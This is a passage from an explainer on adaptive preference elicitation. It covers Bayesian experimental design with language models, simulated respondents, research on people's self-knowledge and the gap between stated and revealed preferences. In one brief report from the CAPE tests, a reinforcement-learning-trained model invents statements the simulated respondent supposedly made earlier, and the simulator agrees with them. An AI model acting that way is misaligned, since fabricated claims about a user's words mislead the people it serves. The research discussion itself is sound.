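Both methods nearly rule out the first description, but the filter doesn't reflect that the answer fits the second better than the third. Like the halving method described earlier, it can't recover from a mistaken answer. If the client needs silence but misheard the question, the filter will reject the true description every time the model proposes it.

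The respondent-side and answer-side formulas always agree if they use one consistent set of probabilities, but a language model doesn't provide one. If it generates a person and then predicts her answer, the combinations of person and answer will have different probabilities than if it generates the answer first and then the person. A designer therefore has to choose an order, and that choice affects which questions look best.

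Choudhury and colleagues start with the person, because a model's uncertainty between "yes" and "no" is easier to measure and more meaningful than its uncertainty over whole paragraphs of text. They also tested the reverse order, which did better than plain prompting but clearly worse than BED-LLM on a set of 100 celebrities. On a set of 100 animals, the reverse order took about 41 hours, compared with two and a half hours for BED-LLM and 26 minutes for plain prompting.

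They also tried showing the model the whole conversation when it predicted an answer, instead of only the hypothesis and the question. Success rates fell in 13 of 15 tests. The usual assumption that an answer depends only on the hypothesis therefore worked better here, at least when the answers came from another language model with no memory of the conversation.

### How much did the calculation help?

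Averaged over all the models and sets of targets, BED-LLM won 37.4 percentage points more games of Twenty Questions than the same language models did with plain prompting. One of the baselines shows where the gain came from. It keeps BED-LLM's hypotheses, filter and candidate questions but chooses by predictive entropy alone. With GPT-4o asking and a second copy of GPT-4o answering, the success rates were:

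| Targets (100 each) | Plain prompting | Predictive entropy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45% | 88% | 93% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| Things | 34% | 49% | 64% |

On average, keeping a filtered list of hypotheses and choosing by predictive entropy added about 26 points, and switching to the full information gain added another 14. So most of the improvement with GPT-4o came from keeping track of the possibilities and comparing several questions, rather than from the formula used to compare them. The formula mattered least for animals, probably because most questions about animals have a clear answer once we know which animal it is. Calculating the full information gain takes almost no extra computation, since both formulas use the same answer probabilities.

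In these games, the questioner could predict the answers well because the same language model asked and answered. The formula mattered more when the questioner's predictions were less accurate. When one language model asked and a different one answered, BED-LLM stayed ahead, but predictive entropy often did little better than plain prompting.

The BED-LLM film study is closer to preference elicitation. A language model used the film ratings of 200 real people to write a paragraph about each person's taste. Another model played the person and answered five multiple-choice questions, each with "none of the above" as its last option. After every answer, BED-LLM recommended ten films, and the model playing the person rated each from 1 to 5 based on the paragraph.

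BED-LLM's recommendations had a higher average rating than those of any other method, with every language model tested. Choosing questions by predictive entropy alone did not improve on plain prompting, probably because the second term of the formula matters more here than in Twenty Questions, where most reasonable questions have a definite answer once the target is known. Even after reading a paragraph about somebody's taste, a model still has to guess many of the answers.

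The ratings measure how well the films matched the paragraph, which was a language model's summary. The original ratings would have allowed a stricter test, since the person had probably rated some of the recommended films.

### Learning from earlier respondents

An experienced adviser also remembers his earlier clients. If most of those who wanted a garden also wanted parking, he can make a fair guess, without asking, that a new client who wants a garden wants parking too. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* applies this idea in a program called CAPE, which learns how a respondent would like a language model to explain things. The respondents are simulated and come from the *PrefDisco* collection.

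Before any interview, the program uses complete preference profiles from earlier respondents to learn which preferences tend to go together. In the interview, it asks about five out of 15 aspects of an explanation, such as humour or formal definitions. The respondent rates each from 1 (avoid) to 5 (strongly prefer) or says she doesn't mind. After every answer, the program uses Bayes' rule to update its predictions for all 15 aspects. After the fifth answer, it passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the explanation.

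The answer to one question can help predict the answer to another. Suppose an adviser has two equally common kinds of client. Among suburban clients, 80% want a garden, 80% want parking and 80% want a spare room. Among urban clients, 20% want each. If a client says she wants a garden, the probability that she is suburban rises from 50% to 80%. The probability that she wants parking therefore rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If she also wants a spare room, it rises to 76%.

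It can never pass 80%, however many other features he asks about, because one in five suburban clients doesn't want parking and he can only identify them by asking about parking.

CAPE's interviews use either expected information gain or predictive entropy, whichever did better in a preliminary test on each data set. In this program, the two rules are closely related. The information-gain version measures what an answer reveals about the hidden factor that links the preferences, which in the example is the kind of client. If the target is instead her whole profile, and she reports each preference reliably, predictive entropy equals expected information gain, as it did for the eight types of client.

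For example, suppose half the clients of each kind prefer a bath to a shower. Asking a client which she prefers gives 1 bit of information about her profile but none about which kind of client she is. The answer is useful to an adviser who needs to know about bathrooms, but it doesn't help predict her other preferences.

CAPE's main competitor was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it tried out many interviews and received a reward depending on how well the final explanation suited the respondent. Another method asked nothing and assumed that everyone had the average preferences. The scores below use a scale where 0 is a generic reply and 100 is a reply based on the respondent's true profile:

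| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Population average, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE had the best score on every data set, but the method that asked no questions scored only 4 to 6 points lower and beat reinforcement learning on three of the four data sets. That method reached 72 to 82 points using only data about earlier respondents. The prompted model didn't have those data, so its low scores are weak evidence of how good its questions were.

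The reinforcement-learning model had seen the same profiles as CAPE, but only indirectly, through its practice interviews. A single reward at the end of an interview doesn't show which of the five questions helped, and the model reused questions across respondents. On the mathematics problems, it asked everyone the same ones. In one medical case, it asked eight respondents with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, and four out of five of its questions got the reply "I don't have a strong preference".

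CAPE changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time when two respondents gave different answers. In one example, it first asked two people whether they wanted a conversational tone, then asked the one who did about humour and the one who didn't about formal definitions. But adapting to the answers isn't enough. Another language model, trained to be a good conversational partner, changed its questions 28% to 44% of the time but scored only 20 to 26, because its follow-up questions were generic.

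The researchers removed one part of CAPE at a time to find out which mattered. Without the learned correlations, the program's predictions stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. A typical respondent cared about only two to four of the 15 aspects. If someone cares about three, five random questions will find only one on average. The correlations let the program use each answer to predict the rest.

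The choice of questions had a much smaller effect. With the correlations in place, five chosen questions closed 24% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, and five random questions closed 21%. It took six random questions to match five chosen ones, a much smaller advantage than with the gamble questions discussed earlier, though the two tests measured different things. A small advantage makes sense here because when all the preferences are linked, most questions about one preference also reveal something about the others, so there is less to gain from finding the best question.

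### When the respondent is also a language model

Of the three programs, only OPEN was tested on people. BED-LLM and CAPE questioned language models that answered from a written profile. The profile sets the model's preferences from the start and doesn't change during the interview. The CAPE researchers acknowledge that real people's preferences can be noisy, inconsistent or still developing, and that their tests don't cover this.

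Testing on simulated respondents particularly favours a method that relies on correlations. Language models wrote the *PrefDisco* personas and their preferences, so CAPE learned patterns in how language models portray people. If a model gives a liking for worked examples to every persona who likes detail, the simulated respondents will show that pattern whether or not real people do. The researchers also held out problems rather than respondents for testing, so they may have tested CAPE on the same personas it learned from.

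The CAPE paper notes that people helped validate the *PrefDisco* protocol, but one of those checks gives limited reassurance. Li and colleagues had three annotators judge which preferences would matter in 20 of their scenarios, and report an accuracy of 61.5% against the annotators' majority view, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. The annotators often disagreed with each other too, so some of the mismatch may reflect how subjective the task is.

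BED-LLM includes tests in which one language model asks the questions and a different one answers, which show how the method performs when the questioner's model of the answers is wrong. But the two language models were trained on much of the same text, and both will tend to give the answer that a description makes most plausible. A person may answer differently because they are bored, embarrassed or unsure what the question means.

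A simulated respondent can also be too agreeable. In most of the CAPE tests, the simulator answered briefly and volunteered nothing. When the researchers let it elaborate, the reinforcement-learning model started to invent things the simulator had supposedly said earlier in the conversation, and the simulator went along with them.

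## How well do people know their own preferences?

A simulated respondent answers from a written profile, so there is always a preference for the program to find. The adviser can't assume this with a person. Suppose the client says that rent matters most to her and then turns down the cheapest flats. She may have no settled preference between rent and the other features, so her answer depends on how the adviser words the question. She may have a settled preference but be wrong about what it is. Or she may know what she wants but be unable to put it into words, just as people can recognise a voice they couldn't describe.

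These problems look alike in a single interview, but they have different remedies:

| What she lacks | What the adviser would see | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A settled preference | Choices that change with the wording or from day to day | Time, practice, asking in several ways |
| Awareness of it | Consistent choices that don't fit her explanation | Learning from her choices |
| Words for it | Consistent choices and a vague or incomplete description | Learning from her choices, or drafting a description for her to correct |

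### Do people have settled preferences?

The best-known evidence against settled preferences comes from experiments with gambles. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of gambles, one offering a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. People chose between the two and, separately, put a price on each. Many chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

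In an invented example, a respondent prefers a 90% chance of $10 to a 20% chance of $50. When the adviser asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each gamble, she says $8 for the first and $13 for the second. Psychologists call it a preference reversal when someone chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the low chance of winning it, while people who choose give more weight to the chance.

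If that is right, the respondent has a constructed preference, meaning that she forms it while answering instead of looking up a stored value, so it depends on how the adviser puts the question. An adviser who asks only for choices and one who asks only for prices could then reach confident posteriors that disagree with each other.

Answering can also change what a person likes. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies, and one dissenting paper, on whether choosing an option makes people like it more and rejecting one makes them like it less. If so, the adviser's early questions could partly create the preference that later ones confirm.

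Economists at first suspected that people were answering carelessly because nothing was at stake. David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with real money in 1979, and the reversals persisted. Plott later proposed a different defence of stable preferences, the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people answer unfamiliar kinds of questions impulsively at first, but discover what they want through practice with real consequences and feedback. Their contradictions should then fade.

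Both views imply that an adviser should be wary of the first few answers to an unfamiliar question, but they differ on what practice does. If people discover their preferences, someone who practises choosing and someone who practises setting prices should end up with the same ranking. If people construct them, each may only become consistent within the format they practised. Plott's view gives the adviser limited reassurance, because few people rent flats often enough to get much practice.

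### How often do people change their answers?

A simpler test is to ask people the same question again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of these came up twice in every session. Sessions were about two days apart on average, and 404 people gave valid answers in at least three of them.

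When people were shown the same pair repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were split between the two patients.

Changed answers alone don't show that preferences changed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a respondent with fixed weights departs from her usual answer 20% of the time when the utility gap is 1.4 points, and 6% of the time when it is about 2.75 points. The whole range of rates that Keswani and colleagues observed could in principle come from fixed weights and ordinary slips.

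They therefore also estimated each person's weights separately for each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their estimated weights agreed on new pairs, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). People with steady answers tended to rely more and more on their most important feature over the sessions. Others used many features throughout, and some of them kept changing how much each feature counted. A model trained on a person's own choices mispredicted 16 percentage points more often for people whose answers and weights were both unstable than for the steadiest people.

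The growing reliance on one feature fits Plott's view, since people may have been working out what mattered to them. Fatigue could also explain it, since attending to one feature is less work than attending to eight. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart from people's choices alone, even over several sessions. The 404 people were a minority of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, and people who return for several sessions may be steadier than most.

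### Do people know why they choose?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what produces their choices. In their view, someone who explains a choice is usually working out a plausible cause afterwards, much as a stranger would, rather than observing her own reasoning. If they are right, a client who says "I chose it for the light" may be wrong about why she chose it.

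Choice blindness seemed to support this. In an experiment published in 2005 by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment.

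Participants then explained choices they hadn't made, and some mentioned details that only the swapped face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that explanations for real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were.

However, someone who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version in which 41 people chose between colour photographs and the program swapped 8 of their choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and showed them all 30 pairs, and participants picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. They wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs, so they weren't guessing. Their pupils had also widened, a common sign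 of surprise, at swaps they didn't report.

Many participants had not reported the swaps because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Of the ten people who never reported a swap, eight said they had made up reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen. They knew what they had chosen, but an adviser who believed their reasons would still have been misled.

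The reply is weaker for the faces that made choice blindness famous. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces with 23 other people, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so people may have forgotten the choice rather than misunderstood the reason for it. Participants also reported fewer swaps when the two faces were similarly attractive. A client who finds two flats about equally good has little reason to object if the adviser mixes them up, so her silence is weak evidence of whether she knows what she wants.

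### When self-reports are accurate

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested self-knowledge in a setting much closer to the adviser's. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, from a table listing nine features of each option. They then rated how much each feature had mattered. The researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained the person's choices.

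The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes. Some of the high scores were easy to get, because about half the people choosing homes used only one feature and just had to name it. Without those people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

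To check whether participants were merely inferring their reasons from their choices, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So participants knew something about their own choices that observers couldn't infer from the choices alone. This could be direct awareness of how they had decided, or general knowledge about themselves, such as remembering that they have always hated small rooms.

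Morris and colleagues also explain why earlier tests may have underestimated how well people know their own preferences. Those tests assumed that everyone adds up weighted features, but only 40% of the participants in the new studies did. The others used shortcuts, such as deciding on one feature or counting the features on which each home was better. A person who always picks the home with the larger kitchen, and says so, could look mistaken to a researcher whose model gives weight to every feature.

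These results are encouraging for an adviser who asks his client about weights. But the participants had just made 100 choices and had been told to pay attention to how they were choosing, whereas an adviser usually asks what matters before his client has compared anything.

### When self-reports mislead

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers asked 50 people when they would want an AI to draft an email for them. They used GPT-5 to generate 16 descriptions of emails that differed in urgency, the effort of replying, the sender's importance, and whether the email was routine. Each person saw 15 pairs and picked the email they would rather have help with. At the end, participants ranked the four features by importance.

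On average, participants ranked urgency first and effort second. But across the 16 descriptions, urgency had no correlation with how often people wanted help, while effort had a correlation of 0.60. Predictions of the choices were correct 57.7% of the time using weights based on the stated rankings, 58.9% using equal weights, and 61.3% using weights based on the group's choices. The last set probably had an advantage because it was derived from the choices it was predicting.

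Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. The average ranks of urgency and effort were nearly tied, at 2.06 and 2.18. A zero correlation for the whole group also doesn't mean that urgency was irrelevant to each person. If half of them want help with urgent emails and the other half prefer to write those themselves, their opposite preferences cancel out in the correlation, even though everyone would be right to call urgency important. The direction of urgency's effect may also have depended on the email, since people seemed keener on help with urgent emails when these were routine, but the study was too small to establish this.

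Handa and colleagues found a similar problem with news articles. They asked participants to rank OPEN's ten features by importance, and these rankings predicted article choices much less well than the weights OPEN learned from pairwise answers. The ranking format explains part of the difference, because reducing OPEN's weights to a ranking also made its predictions worse.

A ranking can lead to poor predictions even when a client knows her preferences perfectly well, because it doesn't record how strong they are. In the earlier example, the client preferred the quiet flat far from work if a quiet street was worth 4 points to her, and the noisy flat nearby if it was worth only 2. In both cases she could truthfully say that a quiet street mattered more to her than saving ten minutes of commuting, which was worth 1 point.

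Keswani and colleagues asked the people who completed all five kidney sessions to score and rank the features and describe their strategy. The people who answered most steadily gave scores that were furthest from the weights implied by their choices. They relied on very few features but reported that more were relevant. The difference between groups was only just significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared rankings or written descriptions instead of scores. One innocent explanation is that people count a feature as relevant if they looked at it, even if it rarely decided their choice.

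### Are a person's choices a better guide than her words?

The studies above mostly restricted self-reports to scores and rankings. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) let people write whatever they liked. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, they wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose for them, and then they made 13 new choices. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the person's first 13 choices and another copy the prompt, and counted how many of the new choices each predicted correctly.

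Participants were paid real money, which could come from a lottery they chose or one an AI chose for them, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. The analysis covers 267 people, excluding six whose prompts were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

| What the AI received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
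| The prompt she wrote | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 of her choices | 74% |

The choices did better than the prompt by three percentage points, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it amounts to only about 0.4 of a question per person, out of 13. The gap looks larger when measured as improvement over what the AI could predict without knowing anything about the person. The prompt added 6 points to that baseline, and the choices added 9.

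A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, so the AI was using the choices about as well as a conventional method would.

Two choices were enough to match the prompt when both came from hard pairs, or both from pairs designed to reveal common departures from standard theory. Two choices from easy pairs, where one lottery was obviously better or the average payouts differed greatly, were not enough. We would expect this because almost everyone answers an easy question the same way, which makes its expected information gain low. However, Ellis and Huang did not calculate information gain or adapt the questions to each person.

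### Did people lack the words?

Ellis and Huang argue that people's main difficulty was putting their preferences into words. They had Claude write a prompt from each person's 13 choices, following the same instructions. With these prompts, the AI predicted 73% of the new choices. This was significantly better than with people's own prompts and not distinguishable from using the choices directly, so a written description can contain nearly all the useful information in the choices.

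This doesn't show that people knew their preferences and merely failed to express them. Someone who misunderstood her own choices would also write a poor prompt, and so would someone who wanted to finish quickly. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and people's averaged 239, so effort may be part of the explanation. Writing a good prompt also seems hard, even for a language model. GPT-5.4 got 71% of its predictions right using prompts it had written itself, no better than with people's own prompts, and 74% using Claude's.

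People may find it harder to put more complicated preferences into words. Suppose, using invented amounts, that someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair cuts every chance of winning in the first to a quarter, so under standard theory she should choose the same prize both times. Unlike Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals, this pattern involves only choices. The study had four opportunities for such patterns, and three-quarters of the participants showed at least one.

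Among people who showed none of these patterns, the choices and the prompt predicted about equally well. Each additional pattern was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the prompt and 2.6 points for the choices. A person who treats certainty as special has more to explain than one who wants the highest average payout, but her choices can show that preference even if she doesn't explain it.

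### Do people know which guide to trust?

The choices predicted answers better than the prompt did for 46% of participants, the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this variation is probably luck, since a single answer out of 13 could decide which did better. But some people may describe themselves well, and if so, it would help them to know that they do.

Ellis and Huang tested this by asking participants, before the new choices, whether an AI acting for them should rely on their earlier choices or their prompt. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better predictor, which is not distinguishable from chance. The comparison included just under 200 people, so it doesn't rule out a modest ability to tell which source predicts better. Participants mostly picked the source they expected to do better, but those who picked the prompt were on average wrong about which was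 more accurate.

Claude's predictions from the choices differed from its predictions from the prompt on 25% of the questions. When given both sources, its prediction matched the one from the prompt in 67% of these cases. GPT-5.4's predictions differed on 28% of the questions, and it matched the prompt in 49% of those. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference between the models comes from how the two companies train them.

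Each question had two options, so whenever the choices and the prompt conflicted, exactly one of them was right. Conflicts made up 25% of questions and the choices were 3 percentage points more accurate overall, so the choices must have been right in about 56% of conflicts and the prompt in about 44%. Claude therefore favoured the prompt, which was the slightly less reliable predictor of what people chose.

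The study covers a narrow kind of decision. A lottery consists only of prizes and probabilities, and participants could see its average payout and other summary figures. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, which favours learning from past choices. By contrast, a client looking for a flat may care about things that no earlier pair of flats included.

### What can people say that their choices can't show?

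A few choices can show how a client weighs the features that differ between her options, but not whether she cares about features that the adviser never varied. If every flat he shows her is on the third floor, he can't learn from her choices that she needs a ground floor for her piano, though she could tell him in one sentence. Lai and colleagues saw this in their email study. In 28% of the written reflections at the end, people mentioned whether they had the information they needed for a reply, which was not one of the four features the researchers had varied.

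People can also state a constraint that would take many choices to establish. Suppose the client can't pay more than $1,500 a month. If she turns down a flat at $1,600, the adviser can't tell whether she has a firm limit or just thought that flat was poor value. If he uses the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum, he also assumes that a good enough flat could make up for any rent. If she tells him the limit is firm, he can remove the more expensive flats from his list.

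People can easily forget constraints, though. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an AI for the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover. It hadn't occurred to her that she needed to mention layovers. Showing her two flights would have revealed the omission, so an adviser shouldn't treat a client's list of requirements as complete.

Knowing the client's aims and reasons helps the adviser interpret choices he has already seen. Suppose she picks a quiet flat because she works nights and sleeps by day. He can infer that a school playground next door would bother her and that a bar open only in the evening might not. If she picked it because she is about to start recording music at home, he should ask about wall thickness. The choice fits both reasons, so he has to ask her which one applies. Her answer could still be a plausible story rather than her real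 reason, but he can test it by showing her a flat beside a playground and one above a bar.

Keswani and colleagues argue that when a person's choices change, learning from those choices alone can't distinguish a considered change of mind from tiredness, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. If the client ignores the commute in her last three answers, she may have learned that she can work from home, or she may be tired and want the interview to end.

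Finally, a respondent can describe what she would want in a situation she hasn't yet faced, such as having a child or losing her job. Her choices between today's flats contain little information about this unless she is already planning for it. But there is also the least evidence that people know their own preferences about such situations. Morris and colleagues tested how well people report on choices they have just made, and note that their results don't extend to choices people expect to make in future.

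## What does the method learn when stated preferences and choices disagree?

Suppose the client tells the adviser that a quiet street matters more to her than a short commute, and then signs for a noisy flat beside the station. The method described so far does not check for this kind of mismatch. It takes her answers as evidence of her preferences and looks for the hypothesis that best explains them, so it learns whatever determines her answers. If the same thing determines her choice of flat, the adviser can rely on what he has learned. Otherwise, he has a precise record of what she says and may mistake it for a prediction of what she will do.

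### One respondent, two preferences

A small model illustrates how much this matters; it and its numbers are made up, as are the other worked examples in this section. Let S be the client's stated preference and R the preference that governs her choices. Each is either "quiet first" or "commute first", and the adviser initially thinks both values are equally likely. He knows from past clients that S and R agree for 70% of people. If he asks her which matters more, her answer matches S 90% of the time. If he watches her make a real choice between a quiet flat and one with a better commute, her choice matches R 80% of the time.

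The stated question reduces his uncertainty about S from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531. To find its gain about R, he needs the chance that her answer matches R. This happens if the answer is right about S and S agrees with R, or if the answer is wrong about S and S disagrees with R:

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

A 66/34 split has an entropy of 0.925 bits, so the gain about R is only 0.075 bits. The same steps for the observed choice complete the table:

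| What the adviser does | Gain about S (bits) | Gain about R (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the stated question once | 0.531 | 0.075 |
| Observes one choice | 0.042 | 0.278 |

If he wants to predict her choices, he learns nearly four times as much from one choice as from one answer, even though the answer is more reliable.

Asking again helps very little. Even if he repeats the question until he knows S for certain, R will differ from S for 30% of clients. That leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty about R, so unlimited repetition gains at most 0.119 bits.

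Meanwhile his confidence keeps growing. Suppose she says "quiet" every time he asks, and he takes S for R:

| Answers of "quiet" | Probability he gives to "quiet first" | Probability warranted for R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 69.9% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 70.0% |

After two answers, he expects to be wrong about one such client in 82, but he will be wrong about nearly one in three. His arithmetic is correct for S, but he mislabels the result, and further answers of the same kind cannot reveal the mistake.

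The mistake also makes him slow to learn from her choices. If he believes that answers and choices reflect a single preference, he starts out 98.8% confident in "quiet first" and still favours it after three choices for the commute. Only a fourth changes his mind, and few clients sign four leases. With the two-variable model, one such choice lowers the probability of "quiet first" from 69.5% to 36%.

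### How large is the gap in practice?

News readers offer a rough comparison for the 70%. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 users of a news recommender stated in their profiles with the articles they clicked on. A user's most-read category was among their stated interests 77% of the time. Random matching would have produced 55% to 62%, depending on the shuffling method, so the profiles were informative but far from complete. The full lists of categories matched much less well. Of all the categories in either a user's stated interests or their most-read categories, an average of only 23% were in both, compared with 14% to 16% by chance. Some of the mismatch may come from the recommender, because users can click only on articles it shows them.

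The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure what people choose. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used data from 1,396 people who said how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Those who called an attribute important tended to give higher ratings to models that other people considered good at it. But when the researchers measured the attribute from the wording of each response, the same people did not prefer the responses with more of it. Researchers using the same ratings could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people reward what they say they value. A rating also commits the person to nothing, which makes it weaker evidence about R than a signed lease.

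### Adaptive questions and a wrong answer model

Taking S for R is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed answer model and how the respondent answers. The BED-LLM games in which a different language model gave the answers were a mild case. Researchers in experimental design have studied more serious cases and found that choosing questions for their information can make the damage worse.

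Suppose the adviser asks how much cheaper a flat would have to be for the client to accept a given commute. She would want $90 off the monthly rent for 30 minutes and $360 off for 60, because each extra minute bothers her more than the last. The adviser assumes she wants a fixed amount per minute. Under that assumption, asking about the longest commute is most informative, because noise in her answer then affects the estimated amount per minute least. So he asks about 60 minutes every time and settles on $6 a minute, which implies a $180 reduction for 30 minutes, twice what she would actually want.

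If he had spread his questions evenly between 0 and 60 minutes, he would have settled on about $4.50 a minute. That is also wrong, but his typical error across all commutes in that range would have been $40 instead of $66.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, found the same effect in a simulation of preference learning. Their program chose among 200 gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. The simulated respondent could take or refuse each gamble offered. The program assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its probability. When respondents followed that theory, random questions eventually led to predictions as good as those from questions chosen by information gain, but more slowly.

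The researchers then generated answers from cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. In this theory, people can distort probabilities and weigh losses differently from gains. The program predicted choices across the 200 gambles less well after 100 chosen questions than after 100 random ones. This disadvantage tended to grow as the mismatch got worse.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, break the error into parts. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best approximation that the assumed model allows, and $\hat f$ what the program actually learns. The average squared error over the cases that matter is then

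$$E[(\hat f - f^*)^2] = E[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + E[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2E[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

The first part is the error from using the wrong model, which no choice of questions can reduce. In the commuting example it is 1,620 squared dollars. The second part comes from learning the wrong version of that model, and is 2,700 for the adviser who asks only about 60 minutes. The third part is zero here, but in more complicated models the two errors can reinforce or partly cancel each other. Expected information gain does not measure how closely the questions resemble the cases that matter, or whether the two errors cancel.

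Tang and colleagues therefore multiply a question's expected information gain by two factors, one that favours representative sets of questions and one that favours questions likely to make the errors cancel. In three simulated problems with a wrong model, the combined rule predicted better than plain information gain or random choice. In two of the three, however, it chose the least representative questions of any method, so representativeness can't fully explain the better predictions. None of the problems involved preferences. A designer also has to set the strength of each factor by hand.

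Other proposals change the calculation itself. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) adds an opponent who can distort the answer model within a fixed limit, and values each experiment by what it would yield in the worst case. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the answer model with a more forgiving measure of how badly a hypothesis fits the data. In its tests, this method could match the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

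A simpler precaution is to assume that answers are noisier than they seem. Sloman and colleagues found that this reduced the disadvantage of chosen questions, but it also meant learning less from each answer. For the gap between S and R, though, it only postpones the problem. Suppose the adviser correctly treats a stated answer as 66% reliable about R. His probability is right after one answer of "quiet", but after two it is 79% when it should be 69.5%, and after ten it is over 99%. He has allowed for the size of the error but treats the errors as independent, even though all ten answers share the same S.

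Robust methods of this kind help when the answers contain the information but the model distorts it. But if the adviser asks only questions about stated preferences, he can learn at most 0.119 bits about R, however he chooses the questions and interprets the answers.

### Modelling both preferences

The most direct remedy is to keep S and R as separate variables in the program and compute the information gain about the one the adviser wants to learn. If he wants to learn R and has already heard one stated answer, repeating the question would gain 0.017 bits and observing a choice would gain 0.251 bits. The program would then select choices without any special instruction, unless observing one took more than 14 times as much effort as repeating the question.

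This requires knowing how S and R are related, and the adviser can learn that only from people whose statements and choices he can match. If half the respondents in a survey say "quiet first" and half the tenants in a separate lease register chose quiet, the two preferences could agree for everyone or for nobody.

Economists have a more elaborate version of the idea. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses people's statements to sort them into types, without assuming that they do what they say. A job-seeker who reports a 90% chance of accepting every offer clearly differs from one who reports 90% for a high wage and 10% for a low one, even if both exaggerate how willing they are to work.

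To see why sorting helps, suppose a researcher wants to know how far poor health makes people stop working. Half the population say that they would stop if they fell ill, and half say that they would carry on:

| Type | Out of work if ill | Out of work if healthy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says she would stop | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Says she would carry on | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The average effect of illness is 15 percentage points. But suppose the first type makes up 80% of ill people and only 20% of healthy people. A simple comparison would then find 52% of the ill and 16% of the healthy out of work, a difference of 36 points. Comparing people who gave the same answers removes the part of this difference due to type.

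Méango and colleagues applied the method to an American survey of older people. In 2016, some respondents under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good or poor, and in 2018 the survey recorded their actual health and work. The stated answers implied that poor health raised the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what people actually did were smaller, and combining the two sources gave results close to these smaller estimates. The difference between what people said and what they did therefore seems to have mattered more here than hidden differences between the healthy and the ill.

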